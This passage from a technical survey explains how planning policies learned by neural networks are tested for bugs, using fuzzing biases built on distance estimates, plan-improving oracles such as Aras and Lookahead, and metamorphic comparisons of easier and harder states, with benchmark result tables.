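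| Steps from cell 1 | Robot is in | Loopiness | Detour | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | cell 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | cell 0 (goal) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The complete run scores 4 on all three measures, which equals the excess cost. After two steps, only the surface bias is above zero. The robot has taken a shortest route from cell 1 to cell 3, so there is no detour between those two cells, and the way back is just as long. But it started one step from the goal and is now three steps away. The surface bias can therefore detect a run that heads in the wrong direction before the other two measures can, which matters if the fuzzer has to stop runs early.

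From cell 3, where policy A is optimal, all three biases are 0 at every step. A walk in cell 3 can move to cell 2, which is a bug with a gap of 2, or to cell 4, which isn't a bug. The plain heuristic bias gives each a probability of 1/2, because both are two steps from the goal. The policy-quality bias, as before, gives cell 2 a probability of 2/3. With complete runs and exact distances, each of the three new biases gives cell 2 a weight of 2 and cell 4 a weight of 0, so the walk always moves to cell 2.

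### What exact distances prove

With h*, a positive detour or surface value at a solvable state proves that the state is a bug. A positive detour value means that part of the policy's run from that state costs more than an optimal path between the same two points. If the run reaches the goal, replacing that part with the optimal path gives a lower-cost plan. If the run never reaches the goal, the state is a bug anyway because it is solvable. A positive surface value means that the cost so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing is more than h* of the starting state, so the policy can no longer reach the goal at optimal cost.

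Exact distances also make it unnecessary to search over pairs of states. A detour in any part of a run is also a detour in the whole run, so comparing the first state with the last is enough. The surface bias is based on an estimated total, the cost so far plus the remaining distance. With exact distances, this total never falls along a run, so its largest rise is also from the first state to the last. Neither shortcut works with hFF, because its errors can make the total fall as well as rise.

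If the run reaches the goal, the surface value is exactly the gap, and subtracting it from the run's cost gives h*. Every bug whose run reaches the goal therefore has a positive surface value. Eisenhut and colleagues state the same for the detour bias, but their proof assumes that a run which is too expensive must contain a detour on the way to its final state. This is not always true in tasks with several goal states. Suppose a robot in a corridor has to turn on a light, with one switch a step to its left and another three steps to its right. The policy goes right and presses the switch, at cost 4, when going left would have cost 2. The surface value is 2, but the detour value is 0 because no cheaper path leads to the state in which the robot stands at the right-hand switch with the light on. A bug whose run reaches the goal is therefore guaranteed a positive detour value only if the run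 ends in one of the goal states that are cheapest to reach.

Loopiness does not prove a bug, even with exact distances. If the robot on the ring could only move +1, the five-step run from cell 1 to cell 0 would be the only plan and therefore optimal. One more step would take the robot from cell 0 back to cell 1, so loopiness would be 4, while detour and surface would both be 0. On a one-way ring with 100 cells, the same optimal policy would have a loopiness of 98.

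The two measures are equal if every action has an inverse of the same cost, because the distance between two states is then the same in both directions. Eisenhut and colleagues prove that, for such tasks, exact loopiness can also be computed from only the first and last states of the run. They hoped to save computation by recognising these tasks automatically, but their tests found none in the benchmark set.

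### False alarms from hFF

Computing h* requires an optimal planner, so the practical versions of all three biases use hFF. In the relaxed task used to compute hFF, a robot that has moved still counts as being in its old position, so returning there takes no actions.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 in a line of cells 0, 1 and 2, and has to fetch an item from cell 2 and bring it back. The best plan takes five actions: two moves out, picking up the item, and two moves back. In the relaxed task, the agent still counts as being in cell 0 after it moves away, so it needs no moves back and hFF is 3. A policy that follows the best plan takes five actions while hFF drops from 3 to 0, so its surface value is 2 even though it made no mistake.

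The error arises on the way out. After the first move, the agent is in cell 1, and the relaxed plan now has to include a move to cell 0 because the agent no longer starts there. The estimate therefore stays at 3 although the agent has made progress. The same happens after the second move, so the estimated total rises from 3 to 5 in two steps and then stays at 5. The detour bias also gives 2, since hFF needs only three actions to get from the first state to the last. hFF can also overestimate a distance and hide a real detour. The size of the error varies between planners, because hFF depends on which relaxed plan the program finds. For example, the implementation in *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) may find a relaxed plan of a different length from the original one.

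An oracle still has to confirm each candidate, so a false alarm does not produce a false bug report, but it does send walks to the wrong places. Even an error that affects all neighbours equally weakens the bias. If every score on the ring were too high by 2, the walk in cell 3 would choose between weights of 4 and 2, and would move to the bug with probability 2/3 instead of always, which is no better than with the policy-quality bias. Eisenhut and colleagues expected many apparent detours to be errors of this kind, and used experiments to test whether enough information remained.

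Schuler and colleagues also tried the LM-Cut heuristic in place of hFF and saw little difference. This did not surprise them, since both heuristics are derived from the same relaxation.

### A budget for running the policy

Eisenhut and colleagues compute the biases with a refined fuzzer that keeps the 2023 budgets of 50 policy actions per run and 200 per step of the walk.

At each step, the fuzzer goes through the neighbouring states one by one, skipping goal states and states that hmax proves to be dead ends. From each of the others, it runs the policy until the run ends or a budget runs out, and computes the bias from the resulting run. Once the 200 actions are used up, it ignores any neighbours it has not examined. If every run takes the full 50 actions, the fuzzer examines only four neighbours, however many there are, and which four depends on the order in which it lists the actions.

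It then chooses the next state according to three rules:

- If the policy has visibly failed from some neighbours, these have infinite weight, and the fuzzer picks one of them with equal probability.
- Otherwise, if some values are negative, it adds the same amount to all of them so that the lowest becomes zero.
- It then picks a neighbour with probability proportional to its value.

The fuzzer discards neighbours with a value of minus infinity. If no neighbours remain, it abandons the walk and starts another. The refined fuzzer also omits the novelty filter, which makes the effect of the biases easier to see.

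The first rule limits how much the choice of bias matters. When the policy fails from a neighbouring state within the budget, the fuzzer never uses the bias values, so the policy-quality bias and all three new biases behave identically. They differ only when the policy reaches the goal from every neighbour the fuzzer examines, or takes so long that the fuzzer stops it.

Comparing pairs of states takes additional computation, though less than running the policy. The detour and loopiness biases need a distance estimate for each pair of states in a run, while the surface bias needs only one per state. A run of 50 actions passes through 51 states, which form 1,275 pairs. In 2023, Schuler and colleagues reduced the computation for the detour bias by sampling a few states from each run (the square root of its length, so about seven for 50 actions).

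### First results on ASNets

The 2023 experiment tested ASNet policies in seven domains. In six of them, either the detour bias or the surface bias had the highest share of confirmed bugs. The detour bias did best in Blocksworld (31.6%, against 19.4% for the policy-quality bias) and Transport (92.2% against 82.3%). The surface bias did best in Storage (67.4% against 64.2%). In Gripper, Satellite and VisitAll, the policy-quality bias already exceeded 90%, which left little room for improvement.

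The exception was Matching Blocksworld, where uniform walks reached 8.3%, the detour bias 1.6% and the surface bias 0.8%. Like the policy-quality bias, these two biases lead walks into dead ends that hmax cannot detect.

### The 2024 comparison

Eisenhut and colleagues repeated the test on a broader set of policies, with ASNets in twelve domains and the graph neural networks of Ståhlberg and colleagues in six. They used the graph neural networks only in domains where those networks work well without extra facts in the state. As before, they used only instances that the policy solves from the initial state. For each instance and bias, the fuzzer had one hour to collect up to 100 states using walks of at most five steps. An oracle that compares states and searches for better plans then had two hours to confirm bugs in each pool. If one bias produced fewer states than another on an instance,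 the comparison used only that many states from each pool.

The table shows the percentage of states that the oracle confirmed as bugs, averaged over five repetitions. All three new biases use hFF.

| Policy and domain | Uniform | Policy-quality | Detour | Surface | Loopiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASNet, Beluga | 35.9 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 41.1 |
| ASNet, Blocksworld | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
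| ASNet, Elevator | 75.0 | 89.8 | 92.6 | 90.6 | 91.4 |
| ASNet, Floortile | 11.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| ASNet, Gripper | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ASNet, Matching Blocksworld | 15.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| ASNet, Satellite | 67.1 | 83.8 | 86.0 | 89.1 | 85.9 |
| ASNet, Scanalyzer | 42.4 | 68.2 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 71.1 |
| ASNet, Storage | 47.6 | 78.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| ASNet, Transport | 62.1 | 79.5 | 81.9 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
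| ASNet, VisitAll | 67.6 | 81.1 | 85.9 | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| ASNet, Woodworking | 55.6 | 78.2 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 75.9 |
| Graph network, Blocksworld | 34.9 | 34.6 | 36.0 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| Graph network, Delivery | 18.2 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| Graph network, Gripper | 24.1 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| Graph network, Miconic | 34.2 | 32.3 | 38.1 | 34.5 | 32.6 |
| Graph network, Reward | 39.6 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 45.8 | 41.5 |
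| Graph network, VisitAll | 41.3 | 59.4 | 51.9 | 51.1 | 58.6 |

At least one of the new biases beat both baselines in eight of the twelve ASNet domains and in four of the six graph-network domains. These counts are weaker evidence for the new biases than they seem, because if all five methods were equally good, one of the three new biases would still come first by chance in about three-fifths of the domains, or about seven of twelve and four of six. The published table doesn't show how much results varied across the five repetitions, so small differences may be noise.

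Comparing a single new bias with the policy-quality bias avoids this problem. For ASNets, the detour bias found a larger share of bugs in ten domains and the same share in the other two, with a median gain of just over two percentage points. For graph networks, it did better in four domains and worse in two. The detour bias therefore seems to be a real but usually small improvement for ASNets.

The gain was largest in Beluga, a new domain based on a logistics problem at Airbus. Parts arrive on a Beluga transport aircraft, wait on racks that can be reached only from the two ends, and have to go to the factory in a given order. The detour bias raised the share of confirmed bugs from 41.7% to 51.8%, while loopiness made no real difference. In Woodworking, the surface bias gained about as much, and loopiness did slightly worse than the policy-quality bias, possibly because many woodworking actions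 can't be undone. If the policy saws a board, no action restores it, so for many pairs of states on the run, there is no path back whose length the loopiness bias could measure.

In Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can trap themselves behind wet paint, every bias that requires running the policy did worse than uniform walks. Unrecognised dead ends are again the likely reason.

In Gripper, a robot carries balls from one room to another. No bias led to a confirmed bug in the ASNet policy among nearly 3,000 states, and Eisenhut and colleagues presume that the policy is optimal there. The graph network did have bugs, but the detour and surface biases found fewer than uniform walks. Errors in hFF can't fully explain this, because the exact versions of the two biases also did worse than uniform walks. The result may still be partly due to hFF, which doesn't count the robot's return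 trips between the rooms because the relaxed task doesn't require them.

### Whether better estimates would help

To find out how much hFF's errors cost, both studies also ran the biases with h*. This is only possible where an optimal planner is fast enough. For the ASNet in Blocksworld, the 2024 pools shrank to the initial state alone, one for each of 21 instances. (Optimal planning was not always the bottleneck. In Storage, the 2023 fuzzer collected more states with the plain h* bias than with the policy-quality bias, because running an ASNet sometimes took longer than solving the task optimally.)

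Exact distances sometimes helped a lot. With the detour bias, the share of candidates confirmed was 89.3% with exact distances (h*) and 62.8% with hFF for the Scanalyzer ASNet, and 28.2% and 15.4% for the graph network in Blocksworld. More often the difference was small, and sometimes hFF did better. The exact surface bias, which in theory carries the most information, did worse than its hFF version in seven of the twelve ASNet domains. In Woodworking, the rates were 66.3% with h* and 83.6% with hFF.

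It did much better in only two ASNet domains, Matching Blocksworld (66.4% against 13.5%) and Floortile (31.4% against 3.9%), probably because both are full of dead ends. The surface bias computes the goal distance of the candidate itself, and h* is infinite for every dead end, including those that hmax misses. The 2023 results support this explanation. In Matching Blocksworld, switching from hFF to h* raised the result for the surface bias from 1.7% to 78.8% and for the plain heuristic bias from 4.2% to 29.7%. Both biases use goal distances, and the 2023 fuzzer discarded any state whose goal distance was infinite. The detour bias, which only measures distances between states on the run, stayed at 1.7%. A better dead-end detector might therefore achieve much of the improvement in these domains without exact distances.

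The two studies report conflicting results for the exact surface bias elsewhere. In 2023 it beat the hFF version in all five domains where both could run, including Satellite, Storage and Transport, but in 2024 it did worse than the hFF version in those three. The group switched to its own implementation of ASNets between the studies, but neither paper explains the reversal.

The scoring may partly explain how the exact distance h* can do worse than the estimate hFF, because the oracle confirms only some of the bugs in a pool. Its searches for better plans also rely on hFF (Eisenhut et al., 2023), so it could more easily confirm bugs found with an hFF-based bias than bugs that only h* reveals. Nobody has tested this, and a test would require an oracle that works differently or instances small enough to check every candidate with optimal planning.

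Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that further biases would help much, because h* gives the biases ideal properties, up to the exact size of the gap, yet the exact versions are generally not much better than the practical ones. This argument is reasonable for biases that the same fuzzer uses in the same way. It applies less to changes to the fuzzer itself, such as the infinite weight for failing states, which overrides even a perfect bias. For future work, they prioritize finding the decisions that cause a bug, extending the method to richer kinds of planning, and using the results to retrain policies. One such extension, by Jain and colleagues, still guides its search with a distance estimate, but the estimate measures how far a state is from violating a safety condition.

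## Confirming a bug by finding a better plan

Computing the best possible score from a candidate state exactly usually takes too much computation, but planning research offers many ways to bound it. Steinmetz and colleagues examined whether such bounds could prove a bug with little computation, and found that they help only if the tester finds a better plan than the policy's.

### What bounds can prove

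An optimistic bound h(s) is never worse than the best possible score $V^*(s)$, and a pessimistic bound H(s) is never better. If the score is a cost, then

$$h(s) \le V^*(s) \le H(s).$$

Admissible heuristics such as hmax give optimistic bounds. The cost of any plan from s is a pessimistic bound, because an optimal plan costs no more than that. Under the qualitative objective, where reaching the goal scores 1 and failing scores 0, a dead-end detector gives an optimistic bound of 0 for states it proves to be dead ends and 1 for all others. Any plan from s gives a pessimistic bound of 1.

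If H(s) is lower than the policy's cost $V^\pi(s)$, then s is a bug, because $V^*(s)$ is at most H(s). The gap is at least $V^\pi(s) - H(s)$. For example, if the policy needs 12 actions and the tester finds a plan with 9, the gap is at least 3. If the shortest plan has 4 actions, the actual gap is 8.

An optimistic bound alone never proves a bug. On the ring of six cells, policy A always moves +1 and needs five moves from cell 1. Every non-goal state needs at least one action, so 1 is a lower bound on the optimal cost. On this ring a shorter plan exists, because the robot can step back to cell 0. If the robot could only move +1, the bound and the policy's cost would still be 1 and 5, but no shorter plan would exist. The two numbers are therefore not enough to tell the tasks apart. Even a bound of 4 wouldn't prove a bug, because the optimal cost could still be 5.

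A lower bound can, however, show that a state is not a quantitative bug. From cell 3, hmax is 3 and policy A needs three moves, so no plan can cost less than the policy's run. Lower bounds can also speed up the search for a better plan. If the policy's run costs 12, a planner can abandon any partial plan once its cost plus a lower bound on the remaining cost reaches 12. Steinmetz and colleagues mention this pruning as an option, but the plan that the search finds would still be the proof of the bug.

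The 2022 fuzzer uses hmax to discard dead ends, but it doesn't use heuristic values to confirm bugs. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is therefore misleading when it describes the 2022 work as using heuristics from classical planning to get around the difficulty of confirming bugs.

### Why comparing two states through bounds adds nothing

Every candidate s comes from a random walk that started in another state $s_0$. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore asked whether comparing the two states could reveal more than looking at s alone. The comparison could show that s is a fuzzing bug, meaning that its gap is larger than that of $s_0$. Under policy A, the gaps of cells 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 2 and 0, so cell 2 is a fuzzing bug relative to cell 3 but not relative to cell 1. Gaps are never negative, so every fuzzing bug has a gap above zero and is also a bug in the ordinary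 sense.

The comparison looks promising because it needs only the change in the lowest cost between the two states. Suppose the policy needs ten more actions from s than from $s_0$, and the bounds show that the states' lowest costs differ by at most three. Then the gap has grown by at least seven, so s is a bug. The same reasoning works if the lowest cost has fallen by at least eight while the policy's cost has changed by only two.

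With bounds in place of exact values, these two tests become

$$V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s_0) > \max\big(|h(s) - H(s_0)|,\ |H(s) - h(s_0)|\big)$$

and

$$h(s_0) - H(s) > |V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(s_0)|.$$

Steinmetz and colleagues argue that there is no other way to confirm a fuzzing bug from such bounds. They then prove that whenever either test succeeds, H(s) is already better than $V^\pi(s)$, so the tester could have confirmed the bug without looking at $s_0$. Their proof is by contradiction, but for finite costs the result also follows from rearranging the tests. Each of them implies

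$$V^\pi(s) - H(s) > V^\pi(s_0) - h(s_0).$$

The right-hand side can't be negative, because no policy does better than an optimistic bound. The left-hand side is therefore positive, which is all the single-state test requires. The comparison is stricter, so it can miss bugs that the single-state test confirms.

A walk from cell 3 to cell 2 shows this even with exact bounds. Policy A's cost rises from 3 to 4, and the lowest possible cost falls from 3 to 2. Both change by 1, so neither comparison test succeeds, although the gap has grown from 0 to 2. The single-state test confirms the bug in cell 2 because the exact bound of 2 is lower than the policy's cost of 4.

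The theorem applies only if the tester has a separate pair of bounds for each state. It doesn't rule out methods that use direct information about how much easier one state is than another, as the later dominance-based oracles do.

### Improving the policy's own plan

If the policy reaches the goal, its run is a plan, and the tester can try to shorten it. Steinmetz and colleagues did this with Aras, an existing tool that Nakhost and Müller (2010) described in *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search*. They developed it to improve the output of planners that work quickly but often produce long plans. If Aras returns a better plan, the candidate is a quantitative bug.

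Aras first tries to delete actions. It goes through the plan from the start, removing one action at a time along with every later action whose precondition no longer holds. If the remaining actions still reach the goal, it keeps the shorter plan; otherwise it restores the old one. For example, if a robot picks up a tool, carries it around and puts it down without using it, removing the pick-up also removes the put-down. This procedure is fast but greedy. Finding the lowest-cost plan that deletions alone can produce is NP-hard, so Aras doesn't attempt it.

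Aras then explores up to L further states from each state along the plan and adds them all to a single graph. It finds the lowest-cost path from the start to a goal state in this graph, then doubles L and repeats the search around the improved plan until time or memory runs out. For a plan with n actions, the graph has at most (L + 1)(n + 1) states, or about 101,000 when n is 100 and L is 1,000. Because Aras builds the whole graph before looking for a path, the new plan can combine pieces from several local searches, even if none of them would have found an improvement alone.

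For example, only the second method works on policy A's run from cell 1. If Aras deletes the first move, the robot stays in cell 1, so none of the later moves is applicable and the plan fails. A local search from cell 1 finds the goal one step away.

In tests on the 2008 planning competition, Nakhost and Müller found that Aras would have lifted any of the planners in third to fifth place to second. It seemed to work best on tasks made up of loosely connected parts, such as transport problems, where one part of a plan can often change without affecting the rest. However, a plan that Aras can't improve may still be far from optimal if every better plan is very different. Aras also needs a plan to start from, so it can't test candidates from which the policy doesn't reach the goal.

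### Running the policy from nearby states

Steinmetz and colleagues developed a second oracle, Lookahead, which uses the policy to find a better plan. It tries every sequence of up to d actions from the candidate and runs the policy from the state where each sequence ends. If a sequence plus the policy's run from its end state costs less than the policy's original run from the candidate, the candidate is a quantitative bug. If the policy fails from the candidate but reaches the goal from one of these end states, the candidate is a qualitative bug.

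For policy A, Lookahead at depth 1 compares the following costs:

| Candidate | Policy's own run | Step back, then policy | Step forward, then policy | Result at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | bug confirmed |
| Cell 2 | 4 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 | undecided |

Taking one step back from cell 2 gives a worse plan, because policy A then turns the robot around at cell 1 and sends it the long way. At depth 2, Lookahead tries two steps back. This reaches the goal at cost 2, which confirms the bug.

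Lookahead works the same way for failures. For example, policy B fails from cells 1, 2 and 3. At depth 1, Lookahead confirms cell 1, because it is one step from the goal, and cell 3, because it is one step from cell 4, where policy B succeeds. Confirming cell 2 requires depth 2, because policy B also fails from both of its neighbours.

When Lookahead confirms a bug, it also shows that the policy could have done better with at most its first d actions replaced. It misses bugs that can be confirmed only by replacing more actions, and increasing d soon makes it too slow. Suppose ten actions are applicable in every state and each run takes 100 actions at 0.2 seconds each, which is typical of these ASNets. At depth 2, there are 100 end states, and running the policy from each takes over half an hour in total per candidate. At depth 3, it takes more than five hours. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore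 set d to 2 and gave each oracle ten hours for a pool of up to 200 candidates. In their 2023 study, Eisenhut and colleagues saved some time by stopping each run as soon as its total cost reached that of the original run.

### Tasks where actions can be undone

In some tasks, later actions can undo the effects of any action. Every candidate is then solvable if the initial state is, because the agent can return to the initial state and follow a plan from there. Every failure of the policy is therefore a qualitative bug, and the tester needs no search to confirm it. Steinmetz and colleagues call this oracle UndoQual. On the ring without the pit, it immediately confirms cells 4 and 5 as bugs in policy C, which moves back and forth between them forever. UndoQual doesn't apply to the ring with the pit, because the robot can't undo the drop.

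InvQuant is the corresponding oracle for cost. If every action has an inverse of the same cost, one plan from the candidate s is to walk back to $s_0$ and let the policy continue from there. The candidate is a bug if this is cheaper than the policy's own run, that is, if

$$V^\pi(s) > c(\text{walk}) + V^\pi(s_0).$$

InvQuant compares two states, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because the right-hand side is the cost of an actual plan from s and is therefore a pessimistic bound for s.

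InvQuant also needs no search, but it has little power to confirm bugs. On the ring without the pit, a walk from cell 5 to cell 2 takes three steps. Going back and letting policy A finish takes 3 + 1 = 4 moves, the same as policy A's own run from cell 2. Extending the walk to cell 1 gives 4 + 1 = 5, again a tie. The same happens on every walk that avoids the goal, because each step towards a lower-numbered cell adds one move to both policy A's run and the way back. Any other step lengthens the way back without lengthening the policy's run. InvQuant therefore misses both bugs. A walk that starts in cell 0 and steps to cell 1 would confirm the bug in cell 1, because going back takes 1 + 0 = 1 move and policy A's run takes 5. But with the policy-quality bias on, a walk never steps into a goal state, because goal states have zero weight.

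Exact inverses may also be rare. Steinmetz and colleagues ran InvQuant in seven domains, but Eisenhut and colleagues found no invertible task when they automatically checked their 2024 benchmarks, which included tasks from all seven domains. The argument can still work without exact inverses. In VisitAll, for example, a robot has to visit a set of places and can't undo a visit, but it can go back to where the walk began and follow the old plan, since the extra visits do no harm.

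### How many candidates the oracles confirmed

Steinmetz and colleagues tested all four oracles on pools collected with the policy-quality bias and the novelty filter on. For failures, they could compare Lookahead with a perfect oracle, which was UndoQual or, in the domains with dead ends, one of their special programs. The table gives the percentage of candidates that each oracle confirmed as bugs. The failure columns cover only candidates from which the policy fails, and the cost columns only those from which it reaches the goal.

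| Domain | Failures: Lookahead | Failures: perfect oracle | Cost: Aras | Cost: Lookahead | Cost: InvQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 65.3 | 100.0 | 20.1 | 49.0 | 5.0 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 0.5 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 8.3 | not applicable |
| Floortile | 0.7 | 4.6 | 49.0 | 33.7 | not applicable |
| Gripper | no failures | no failures | 90.1 | 15.2 | 0.5 |
| Satellite | 88.2 | 100.0 | 37.4 | 70.5 | 1.0 |
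| Scanalyzer | 40.7 | 100.0 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 0.1 |
| Spanner | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not applicable |
| Storage | 88.5 | 100.0 | 23.4 | 13.9 | 0.4 |
| Transport | 97.8 | 100.0 | 48.6 | 37.1 | 1.5 |
| VisitAll | 19.8 | 100.0 | 15.4 | 12.2 | 2.9 |

Steinmetz and colleagues call these percentages recall, a word that usually means the share of all actual bugs that a test finds. Here the denominator includes candidates that are not bugs. In Floortile, for example, Lookahead confirmed 0.7% of the failures, which is about 15% of the actual qualitative bugs, because only 4.6% of the failures were avoidable. For cost, nobody knows the true number of bugs, so the 12.3% in Scanalyzer could be most of them or a small part. (In Spanner, every plan is optimal, so 0% is correct.)

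For failures, Lookahead came close to the perfect oracle in Transport and did well in Storage and Satellite, where changing one or two actions was usually enough for the policy to reach the goal. But it missed about 80% of the qualitative bugs in VisitAll and 59% in Scanalyzer. The pools may have favoured Lookahead, because the biased fuzzer adds failing neighbours of states from which the policy succeeds, and one step may lead back to such a state. However, Steinmetz and colleagues report similar results for pools collected without the bias.

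For cost, neither Aras nor Lookahead is consistently better. One reason may be that Lookahead can change only the first two actions before the policy chooses the rest, while Aras can shorten any part of the run. This could explain the large difference in Gripper. But Aras stays close to the original plan, while the policy may take a completely different and much shorter route from a state two steps away. This may explain Lookahead's advantage in Blocksworld and Satellite.

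Using several oracles together helps where they find different bugs. In Blocksworld, all three cost oracles confirmed 56.5% of the candidates, compared with 49.0% for Lookahead alone. In VisitAll, they confirmed 23.1%, compared with 15.4% for Aras alone. In Transport, adding the other two oracles to Aras raised the share confirmed by only 0.2 percentage points. The results for Matching Blocksworld and Floortile are less reliable because the policy reached the goal from only about 50 and 20 candidates, respectively.

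### A second test with planners as oracles

In 2023, Eisenhut and colleagues tested the same policies again with uniform walks and added planners as oracles. One was A*, a search algorithm that finds an optimal plan if its heuristic is admissible. They also combined Aras with enforced hill climbing so that it could handle failures. Enforced hill climbing is a fast search method that repeatedly looks for a nearby state with a lower hFF value. They left out InvQuant, which had found hardly any bugs in 2022, and UndoQual, which applies only to special cases.

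Each oracle had four hours per instance, and those that search for plans had at most 30 minutes per candidate. The table shows the percentage of candidates that each oracle confirmed as bugs of either kind in six of the nine domains. The last column counts a candidate if any oracle in the study confirmed it, including the dominance-based ones.

| Domain | A* | Aras with hill climbing | Lookahead | Any oracle |
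|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 3.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Gripper | 83.8 | 84.1 | 45.6 | 84.1 |
| Matching Blocksworld | 9.6 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 11.6 |
| Satellite | 53.0 | 54.5 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| Storage | 32.6 | 32.6 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 34.4 | 35.3 | 29.5 | 35.6 |

A* does surprisingly well, given that optimal planning was infeasible on most of these benchmarks in 2022. But the comparison includes only candidates that every listed oracle had time to process. If A* spends the full 30 minutes on each candidate, it gets through only eight in four hours, so hard instances contribute few candidates to the table. When A* finishes, it is the only one of these oracles that can also show that a candidate is not a bug, because it finds an optimal plan.

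Aras with hill climbing confirmed more bugs than Lookahead in all six domains in the table. In Blocksworld, which the table omits, Lookahead again did particularly well and found more bugs than the strongest combination of oracles.

### Why an unconfirmed candidate is not cleared

If any of these oracles except A* finds no better plan, either none exists or the oracle didn't search far enough, in which case it can miss serious bugs. On a ring of 100 cells without a pit, policy A has 49 quantitative bugs, in cells 1 to 49. Lookahead at depth 2 confirms only the ones in cells 1 and 2. From cell 3, the policy takes 97 moves when three are enough, but Lookahead would have to search to depth 3 to find the shorter plan. Aras would find it quickly, since it keeps widening its search around the policy's plan.

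The same limitation affects tests that use search to check whether a task is solvable. The planner in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* needs no model of the task, because it only has to observe the state that a sequence of actions leads to. Finding a plan shows that the task is solvable, but the planner searches only to a fixed depth, so a longer plan may exist even when it finds none.

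Later results show that an oracle can miss many bugs. Sievers and colleagues tested a newer Blocksworld policy on 3,983 candidates from which it reaches the goal. Aras confirmed 32.2% as bugs. Combining Aras with dominance-based oracles and comparisons between policies confirmed 77.4%, so at least two-thirds of the candidates that Aras had left undecided were bugs.

For failures, the difference was sometimes even more misleading. In Floortile, the combined oracle confirmed nearly 250 of 2,569 failures (9.6%) as bugs, while hill climbing confirmed none. Hill climbing's result alone might have suggested that all the failures were unavoidable. The other 90.4% are still undecided.

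## Confirming a bug by comparing states or policies

Searching for a better plan can take minutes per candidate, but a tester can sometimes prove a bug with less computation by comparing the policy's runs from two related states. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows.

Suppose a route planner reports that the shortest route between two towns is 80 km long. Checking this number would mean solving the problem again by other means. But if someone adds a road to the map and the planner then reports 90 km, it has made a mistake, because an extra road can't make the shortest route longer. A rule like this, which relates a change in the input to a change in the output, is called a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), an article on a tool for testing learned policies, notes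 that satisfying such relations is necessary for correctness but not sufficient. For example, a route planner that always adds 10 km would satisfy the rule about extra roads and still be wrong. Testers mostly work out these relations by hand, and *GENMORPH*, which generates them for some Java methods, is one of the few attempts to automate this.

A policy that succeeds from a harder state should also succeed from an easier one. If it reaches the goal from s but fails from an easier state t, then t is a bug. Since s is solvable, t must be too, so the tester doesn't need to find a plan from t.

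### Hand-written rules in three games

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule in a testing program called π-fuzz. Earlier metamorphic tests of driving systems prescribed individual actions, for example that a car should slow down by 25% in rain, so the tester had to know how a good driver behaves. π-fuzz compares the outcomes of whole runs instead, so the tester only needs to know which of two states is easier.

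Some of their tasks involve chance, so their definition of "easier" has to allow for it. A state t relaxes a state s if, for every policy that starts from s, there is a policy from t that succeeds with every random seed for which the first one succeeds. Write $P_\phi(\pi, s)$ for the probability that policy π meets the failure condition φ from s, and $P^*_\phi(s)$ for the lowest such probability that any policy achieves. If t relaxes s but π fails more often from t than from s, then

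$$P_\phi(\pi, t) > P_\phi(\pi, s) \ge P^*_\phi(s) \ge P^*_\phi(t).$$

Some other policy therefore fails less often from t than π does, which makes t a bug under the failure-avoidance objective.

The group wrote rules for making states easier or harder in three games, and trained a neural network to play each one:

| Game | Task | Easier state | Harder state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | drive along a two-lane road without a collision | one car fewer ahead | one more car, at a safe distance |
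| LunarLander | land a spacecraft on its legs | lower ground | higher ground |
| BipedalWalker | walk across rough terrain without falling | smoother terrain | rougher terrain |

π-fuzz collects test states by random walks and runs the policy from each. If the policy fails, the basic oracle tries up to 500 harder versions of the state, and a success from any of them proves that the original state is a bug. If the policy succeeds, an extended oracle tries up to 500 easier versions and reports those from which the policy fails. Each version differs from the original by a single change. A policy that fails from one state is unlikely to succeed from a much harder one, so large changes would rarely produce a useful comparison.

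To deal with chance, both oracles use the same random seed for the two runs they compare. They report a "seed-bug" when the policy fails but another policy would have succeeded with that seed. A seed-bug may not be a true bug, because a choice that turns out badly with one seed may still be the best on average. A third oracle therefore compares failure probabilities, which it estimates from 30 runs per state. In Highway, it took about ten seconds per test state, while the basic oracle took 0.4 seconds.

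*Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025), a doctoral thesis, reports averages over eight 24-hour test runs. Highway is simple enough to compute what the best policy would achieve, which provides a perfect oracle. The basic oracle found 73.5 seed-bugs, compared with 82.0 for the perfect one. The oracle that estimates probabilities found 631.6 bugs, compared with 650.1. In the other two games, LunarLander and BipedalWalker, the basic oracle found 34.6 and 13.3 seed-bugs respectively. The extended oracle found about 16,000 more in Highway alone, but up to 500 of these can be variations of a single test state, so many probably reflect the same mistake.

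### How the comparison excludes false alarms

If a crash is unavoidable from some state, it is also unavoidable from every harder version of that state. The policy then fails from all of them, so the basic oracle reports nothing. An oracle that reported every failure would have included these unavoidable crashes, which were common. In LunarLander and BipedalWalker, Enişer used a search limited to 15 minutes to check whether failures were avoidable, and concluded that at least half were not.

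The guarantee holds only if the rules make states easier. In Highway they clearly do, because the other cars never change lane or speed, so driving that avoids a crash still avoids one when a car is removed. That smoothing makes every terrain easier to cross seems reasonable but is less obvious.

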